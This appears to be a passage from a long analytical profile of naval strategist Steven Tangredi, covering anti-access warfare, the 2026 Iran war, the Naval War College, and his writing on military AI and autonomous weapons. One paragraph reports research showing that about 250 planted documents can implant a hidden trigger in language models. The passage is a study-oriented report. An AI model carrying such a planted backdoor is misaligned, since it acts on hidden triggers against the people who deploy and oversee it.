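- Navies have always tried to find and hit each other from further away, so the problem is not new.
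- "Denial" sounds like an accomplished fact. Maps show red arcs around China or Iran as no-go zones, but a long-range attack depends on a chain of steps, and the Navy can interrupt any of them.
- The term encourages planners to think about fighting from outside the arcs, when the Navy can also fight from within them.
- The Navy already understands the problem, and dwelling on it distracts from what comes next.

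Tangredi supported Richardson's appeal to stop using the term "A2/AD", but for a different reason. Richardson had called A2/AD "sort of an aspiration rather than any kind of a strategy", according to The Diplomat's *Being Realistic About Engagement With China and the A2/AD Threat* (2016). Tangredi thinks that anti-access is a strategy, and that the acronym obscures this by tying it to tactics. He would keep "A2/AD" for discussions of particular weapons and say "anti-access" for everything else. He also accepts that the Pentagon understands the military problem, but not that anyone understands the political and economic one. Richardson's appeal did not persuade the rest of the department, where the deputy secretary, Robert Work, had used the term for more than fifteen years.

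In his 2018 article, Tangredi used this complaint to argue for reorganising policy. He began with the acronym, which most people use to describe weapons. Debates that start from it soon turn to whether Chinese missiles can sink American aircraft carriers.

But a defender can also use trade, diplomacy, law and the media, often in peacetime, and the Defense Department does not control the means of responding. The Pentagon's 2012 concept briefly mentioned such methods but otherwise dealt only with fighting. Few officials elsewhere in government consider them their responsibility either. Specialists on China study its maritime militia and specialists on Russia study its naval base in Syria, but nobody examines these as parts of a strategy to push the United States out. Tangredi therefore wants the whole government to plan together.

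He illustrates the argument with a crisis over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, in which China gets its way without its fleet leaving port. Beijing might announce that it did not rule out using tactical nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of its DF-21 missiles have nuclear warheads, so Washington would have to take the threat seriously. China might also threaten to sell its foreign investments or stop exporting rare earths, the minerals used in many high-tech products. American intelligence put China's share of the rare earth market at 95 per cent in 2013. Countries with no defence treaty at stake might then decide to stay out. Tangredi does not think the same threats would work over Japan or South Korea, which the United States has formally promised to defend.

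Each threat would fall to a different department. Diplomats could look into an arms control treaty for Asia. The Commerce Department could stockpile rare earths, though Tangredi wondered whether any planner there had ever heard the word "antiaccess". The Treasury could work out whether the United States could cancel the government bonds that China holds without wrecking the bond market.

He considered three ways to coordinate all this: a special assistant on the National Security Council staff, a strategy document signed by the president, and a "czar" with independent authority. He preferred the special assistant as the simplest and cheapest, but admitted that the post would depend on one person's skill and access to a very busy national security adviser.

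China did restrict exports of several rare earths in April 2025, but over American tariffs rather than territory. The threat was therefore realistic, though the episode does not show that Beijing uses trade as part of a plan to keep American forces away. Tangredi's argument is weakest here, because a government may put economic pressure on its neighbours, arm its fishermen and fortify reefs for separate reasons, and he gives little evidence of a single strategy behind them. He concedes that officials might start to see conspiracies everywhere, and replies that America's likely opponents are easy to identify, but knowing who the opponents are does not help an official decide which of their actions belong to the same strategy.

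Like Tangredi, whom he does not cite, Callahan (2025) wants the State and Commerce departments to work with the military command in the Pacific. In *Increasing Operational Access*, Callahan, an army planner, focuses mostly on persuading Asian governments to let American forces use their ports and airfields before a crisis. He notes that the US government has taken resources away from its aid agency, which had helped to build goodwill in the region.

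### Chinese readers and the war with Iran

The Naval Institute Press reissued *Anti-Access Warfare* in paperback in March 2023. China's People's Liberation Army has also translated the book, according to Tangredi's biography at the audiobook publisher Tantor. If so, Chinese officers wanted to know how an American strategist would break through their defences.

Taiwan's defence ministry translated one of his articles, *Keep War Confined to the ‘Seas’*, in February 2023. In it he argues that American plans to strike the Chinese mainland could provoke attacks on American territory, and that the United States should limit the fighting to the sea, space and cyberspace. His proposal partly answers the objection about nuclear weapons, although China would also have to accept the limit.

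The US-Israeli war with Iran in early 2026 was a harder test of the book's thesis. In RSIS's *Iran’s Sea Control Does Much More Than Close the Strait of Hormuz*, written days after the ceasefire of 8 April, John Bradford describes Iran's approach as an anti-access strategy. He defines the term almost as Tangredi does, as keeping a superior military away from one's region, though he does not mention Tangredi.

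According to Bradford, Iran's missiles, drones, mines and fast boats made American surface ships leave nearby waters before the first strikes, although an undated Chinese analysis, SCSPI's *Iran’s Area Denial Strategy Versus the US’s Maritime Strength*, had judged Iran too weak to shut the US Navy out of the Gulf completely. Iran then attacked at least 25 commercial vessels. About 140 ships are known to have passed through the Strait of Hormuz in the first 25 days of March, roughly as many as in a single day before the war. Iran let friendly countries' ships through and charged others a toll of about two million dollars.

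This was only a partial success as anti-access warfare. American carriers launched their strikes from beyond the range of most Iranian weapons and nearly eliminated Iran's navy. But Bradford thought Iran was heading for a strategic win because it still controlled the Gulf's exports after the ceasefire. A commentary in the National Security Journal argues that rising fuel prices were enough to make President Trump halt the war. Rambir Singh Mann, a retired Indian general writing for CIMSEC in August 2026, likewise thought inflation put more political pressure on Washington than the military situation did.

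If they are right, Tangredi was right to stress economics. His chapter on Iran had "economic threats" in its title. But the war also blurs his distinction between weapons and extrinsic events. Higher fuel prices in America count as extrinsic under his definition, yet Iran caused them by firing on ships inside the contested region.

The result also counts against his claim that anti-access mostly fails against a stronger maritime power. The Hoover Institution's *A Ship’s A Fool To Fight A Fort*, published in September 2026, goes further, arguing that land-based missiles and cheap drones have overturned centuries of assumptions about naval dominance. One war is not enough to establish that, but Mann was still describing disrupted shipping and an American failure to control the strait more than four months after the ceasefire.

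## Future warfare studies and AI at the Naval War College

Tangredi wrote his later articles on anti-access warfare at the Naval War College, which he joined in October 2016 as professor of national, naval and maritime strategy. In February 2017 the college's president, Rear Admiral Jeffrey Harley, founded the Institute for Future Warfare Studies (IFWS) to study how war might change and what ships and weapons the Navy would need decades later. Tangredi became its head that May. On 12 March 2019 the college made him the first holder of its Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies. He took over as editor of the *Naval War College Review* from Jon Caverley with the summer and autumn 2025 issue. The autumn 2026 issue, *Volume 79, Number 4* (2026), still lists him as editor in chief.

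Leidos, a defence and technology company, pays for the chair through the Naval War College Foundation. According to the U.S. Naval War College, the holder's work includes assessing potential military systems. Leidos built the experimental unmanned ship *Sea Hunter*, so it has a commercial interest in some of these systems. But Tangredi has mostly urged the Pentagon to be more careful about buying AI, advice that a vendor is unlikely to welcome.

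Sources disagree about whether he still runs the institute, but he had probably given up the post by 2021. His U.S. Naval War College profile describes him as the institute's director since May 2017, but the profile's heading places him in a different body, the Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute. In 2021 TechConnect World put the directorship in the past tense. A later podcast page, for Americans for Stronger Navy's *Charting the Course*, calls him director again, but its writer may have copied the profile. He probably still holds the chair, since it is named in the biography sold with the 2025 paperback of *Algorithms of Armageddon*, one of his books on AI, written with Galdorisi. However, the *Review* gives only his title as editor.

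### How the institute worked

When IFWS opened, at least thirty other organisations in or around the Defense Department were already studying the future. Tangredi wrote in *We Want Your Input* that his institute would differ by examining the effects, to 2050 and beyond, of decisions the Navy faced soon, and by choosing issues that no other defence office was studying. Each working paper would state a problem and a proposal, then give the arguments for and against, the costs, the risks and the alternatives, without advocating anything. He also invited outsiders to comment and write their own papers.

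This approach depends less on forecasting than his earlier surveys did. Planners can know, without predicting the wars of 2050, that a ship ordered now may still be in service then.

Tangredi wrote the first working paper himself and published it in August 2017 as *A Preliminary Examination of the Proposal to Add Sea-Based Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missiles*. The proposal came from MITRE, a federally funded research organisation. Congress had asked for three independent studies of what the fleet might look like in the 2030s, and MITRE's study proposed arming ships with a conventional version of the Pershing II, a nuclear missile that the US Army had based in West Germany in the 1980s.

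The Navy's problem was both range and speed. China's DF-21D anti-ship missile can reach an estimated 1,450 km, while the Navy's main carrier fighter had a combat radius of about 720 km without refuelling. Tomahawk cruise missiles could fly far enough, but at about 890 km an hour they would take more than an hour and a half to cover 1,450 km, long enough for a truck carrying a DF-21D to drive away. A ballistic missile would cover that distance in well under half an hour.

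Tangredi listed the proposal's advantages as the Pershing II's 1,770 km range, its proven technology and the absence of any treaty banning such missiles at sea. He thought a "carrier killer-killer" might also strengthen deterrence. However, a Pershing II weighed 16,451 pounds, and the Navy's standard launch cells could take only 9,020. The Pentagon would probably need at least a decade to field the weapon, and China might have longer-range missiles by then. Having the missile might also tempt American planners to strike the Chinese mainland.

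MITRE suggested buying 264 missiles at $15 million each, which comes to nearly $4 billion. Eleven new ships to carry them might add about $5.5 billion, at Tangredi's rough figure of $500 million a ship. His cost table mixes one-off expenses with the price of a single missile and gives no total, so readers cannot easily compare the proposal with alternatives such as longer-range aircraft. He concluded that the Navy should study the idea rigorously, and he suggested cheap experiments such as firing an existing artillery rocket system from the deck of an amphibious ship.

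A reader who commented on Tangredi's invitation objected that an opponent might mistake a first strike with these missiles for a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear weapons. The reader also asked whether American forces could find and hit a Chinese launcher before it moved. The paper lists a nuclear response as "not likely" but gives no reason. Yet it cites the same danger as an argument against Prompt Global Strike, a rival proposal to fire conventional intercontinental missiles from the United States.

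In *Fight Fire with Fire*, the magazine version of the paper published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Tangredi answers that a launch from American soil could more easily look nuclear. That is reasonable, but he also considered firing the missiles from converted Ohio-class submarines, whose sister ships carry nuclear weapons. China would also have as much trouble telling whether an American Pershing was nuclear as outsiders have with the DF-21. Tangredi later argued for confining a war with China to the sea, which also counts against the proposal because the missile was mainly for hitting targets on land.

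### Four questions about AI

In his writing on new technology, Tangredi repeatedly asks how it would support strategy, whether it improves on current capability, what it would cost, and what new vulnerabilities it would create.

He has applied them to AI mostly with George Galdorisi, a retired naval aviator who works at a Navy research centre. The two edited *AI at War* (2021), a collection of twenty essays whose contributors include a former deputy defence secretary and a former head of the National Security Agency. In the introduction, as quoted in a review, they write that AI could be the most beneficial technology of the century but is "undoubtedly the most hyped" of the past two decades.

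Galdorisi and Tangredi come closest to setting out all four questions together in *From AI Hype to AI Proof*, a prize-winning essay of the same year. On strategy, they criticise the Pentagon's "holistic" plan to apply AI to all its data, because Congress cannot tell from it what problem the money would solve. They prefer Project Maven, a programme to search drone video for possible terrorist targets. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch, so the need was obvious.

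It is harder to show that AI would improve on current capability. Defence officials often suggest using it to predict when machinery will break down, but the Navy has analysed vibrations in ships' engines for this purpose since the late 1970s, using ordinary software. AI would have to outperform that software by enough to justify the expense.

Data is part of the expense of naval AI. Online companies get theirs almost free from their customers' searches, but a navy often has to buy sensors, deploy them and pay people to label the results. Galdorisi and Tangredi expected the sensors to cost more than the algorithms. Since 2021, general-purpose models have reduced the need for hand-labelled data, and the price of running AI has fallen steeply, so sensors may now account for an even larger share of the cost.

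### The argument of "Sun Tzu Versus AI"

The question about vulnerabilities led Tangredi to his best-known article on AI, *Sun Tzu Versus AI* (2021). The US Naval Institute chose it as its General Prize essay for that year, and Taiwan's defence ministry published a translation in October. Tangredi (2021) argues from these premises:

1. AI is a set of statistical techniques. It compares new information with past data and looks for an approximate fit, so false data leads to false answers.
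2. Companies have designed most commercial AI on the assumption that nobody is deliberately deceiving it. A shopper who clicks on tennis racquets for fun will soon see advertisements for tennis clothes.
3. The Pentagon expects to build its military systems from commercial AI.
4. War depends on deception, as the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu taught, so an enemy will supply false data on purpose.
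5. China and Russia can deceive on a much larger scale than Iraq, Serbia or the Taliban could. American forces have grown used to accurate information since the Cold War and will have less of it in a war between great powers.
6. AI processes information faster but does not make it more accurate.

He concludes that when sides are roughly equal in power, the one with the most accurate data will have the advantage, not the one with the best AI. He therefore argues that the Pentagon should spend at least as much on sensors as on AI. Before buying a system, it should ask whether the necessary data will be available in a contested area, whether the system will still help if some of the data is missing or wrong, and whether engineers can design it to anticipate and identify deception.

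Most of this is persuasive, but the premise about commercial AI is too broad. Banks and email companies routinely face people trying to deceive them, and they use AI to catch fraud and block spam. Lindsay (2023) makes the point more carefully in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. This version allows for dishonest customers, since a bank can still rely on courts, contracts and a steady supply of records.

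Tangredi's remedy also has a problem. He recommends more sensors, which an enemy can fool too, though he criticises officials who thought after 1991 that more sensors would eliminate deception. Extra sensors help most when they are of different kinds, because a decoy tank that looks real to a camera may give off no engine heat.

He also claims that AI changes neither the nature nor the character of war. Military writers usually use "nature" for what is permanent about war and "character" for what changes with weapons and society. Tangredi defines the character of war as deception, which makes his claim true almost by definition and leaves open how much AI will change the way armed forces fight.

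The article's description of AI quickly became outdated. In 2021 Tangredi wrote that AI could simulate two human abilities, speech and visual recognition. By 2026 general-purpose models could write software, carry out long tasks and compare conflicting reports, so a system that looks for signs of deception is now much easier to imagine.

They have also given deceivers new opportunities. In October 2025 researchers from the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden trigger into language models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but the result supports Tangredi's warning that an enemy could corrupt commercial AI before the Pentagon buys it. He has since pressed developers to audit who wrote their software, for instance in remarks reported in GovCIO Media's *Navy Academics*.

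### Speed and "Algorithms of Armageddon"

A month after the "Sun Tzu" article, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) published *Algorithms of Armageddon*, a paper that preceded their book of the same name. They argue that war often moves too fast for the brain to make the right decision. They want AI to give commanders better information in time, and they complain that shrill public debate is delaying this while China and Russia invest heavily.

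A 1988 disaster shows both the appeal and the limits of this idea. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. The crew had only minutes to decide, and some of them reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Better software might have drawn attention to the mistake, but the ship's computers already showed the correct data.

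Galdorisi and Tangredi's book *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024) explains military AI to general readers. Gerstell, in *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*, quotes its forecast that "if current trends continue", the United States will not be the future leader in AI, and specifically in its military uses. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, with the best Chinese open models some months behind. This counts against the general forecast but does not settle the military part, since a country with slightly weaker models could still put them into weapons sooner.

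Boyce (2025), in *Book Review*, draws the lesson from the book that America must master military algorithms to remain dominant. The CIA analyst Ana P. (2026), in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, finds that the book describes the risks and some hypothetical wars but does not settle the debates. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, wrote the foreword but did not endorse every conclusion. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24-19* (2024) quotes him as sharing the concern that the true danger is people using AI to control other people, not AI controlling humans.

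### Lethal decisions without direct human input

In remarks that Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reported some time after October 2023, Tangredi also argued that unmanned systems in wartime will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input. He pointed to the Triton, a surveillance drone that operators control from the United States. A technologically advanced enemy would have good reason to jam the control link or attack the satellites that carry it. An armed drone that had to wait for permission to fire would then be useless when a commander needed it.

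The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts them off from their operators. Their use shows that jamming encourages autonomy, but not that machines must also decide whom to attack, since a person has usually chosen the target already.

Lawyers who oppose such weapons argue from the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may change after launch. A drone without a communications link cannot receive news of a ceasefire, and it may not recognise a crew trying to surrender. If it attacks the wrong ship, a court may struggle to decide who was responsible.

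Defenders of autonomy can reply that navies have long used mines and homing torpedoes, which find their targets after a person has released them. The commander makes the legal judgement in advance and is responsible for it. Pentagon policy, as revised in January 2023, also required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve every shot. This argument is much stronger for a weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes than for a drone that patrols for a day in a strait full of merchant ships.

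Safety critics worry more about escalation. In a fictional history from NDU Press (2018), AI systems push the United States and China into a limited nuclear exchange in less than two hours, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons and national leaders authorise the nuclear strikes themselves. A story cannot show how likely this is, but it shows that a human decision may be worth little if machines leave no time to think. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) predicts that military AI will make human judgement more important, and warns that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to decide.

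More recent work has mostly reinforced this concern. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Volume 10, Issue 4* (2026), Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf draw on wargames to argue that uncritical use of generative AI in command is a strategic risk. They fear that officers will perfect their control systems but lose the art of command. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) introduces a commentary recommending that armed forces judge AI by how well it fits into a team with people, as well as by its reliability, and that they design command structures that preserve human judgement.

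The most difficult objection for Tangredi comes from his own work. If AI is easy to deceive, an enemy might trick an autonomous weapon into sinking a neutral ship. Jamming makes this worse because it can cut the weapon off from outside data as well as from its operator. Defense Daily's *Navy Experts Outline AI Challenges*, from late 2024 or after, lists deception and incomplete data among Tangredi's main concerns for developers. At the event GovCIO Media covered, he asked at what point a system with less and less data stops producing useful answers. Designers of a lethal weapon would have to find that point before a war and make the weapon hold fire beyond it. In arguing that machines "will need" to decide, Tangredi assumes, but has not shown, that holding fire would do more harm than the mistakes.

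### The *Review* and the college since 2025

Tangredi's own recent research is historical. His first issue as editor of the Naval War College Review, *Volume 78, Number 2* (2025), includes his article on four competing paths to American naval aviation. He uses the college's archives to find lessons for designing a future fleet. His editorial, which CDR Salamander quoted in March 2026, is mostly about the journal's purpose. He wants the journal to advise naval leaders on scholars' ideas and train younger analysts, and he writes that "new plans and analyses are urgently needed".

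The 2026 issues show what he considers worth publishing, though he need not agree with every contributor. The winter issue of the Naval War College Review, *Volume 79, Number 1* (2026), opens with Ian Easton's study of Chinese surprise attacks and deception. The spring issue, *Volume 79, Number 2* (2026), concentrates on AI. Its lead article, by Jonathan Compton, examines AI, mass and deception in a conflict between the United States and China, and Chris Demchak writes about the staff that navies need to make AI resilient to cyberattack. Tangredi warned about these vulnerabilities in 2021. In the autumn issue, Charles Edward Gehrke argues that wargames teach officers to recognise threats, not to predict the future.

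Wargames may soon matter more at the college. On 9 November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its students and faculty that military schools had become too civilian. He announced a memorandum ordering the schools to concentrate on warfighting and to use wargames to evaluate students' decisions. In *The Hegseth Grenade*, Rubel (2026), a professor emeritus who once directed wargaming at the college, welcomes the wargames but thinks they should explore new ideas instead of weeding out officers. He also wants the college to develop strategy for the Navy again, as it did before the Second World War, when students took part in games about a future war with Japan. He writes that research became separate from teaching after the war. Tangredi works on the research side, so Rubel's reform would bring work like his closer to the classroom, while Hegseth's might change little for him beyond what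 his colleagues teach.
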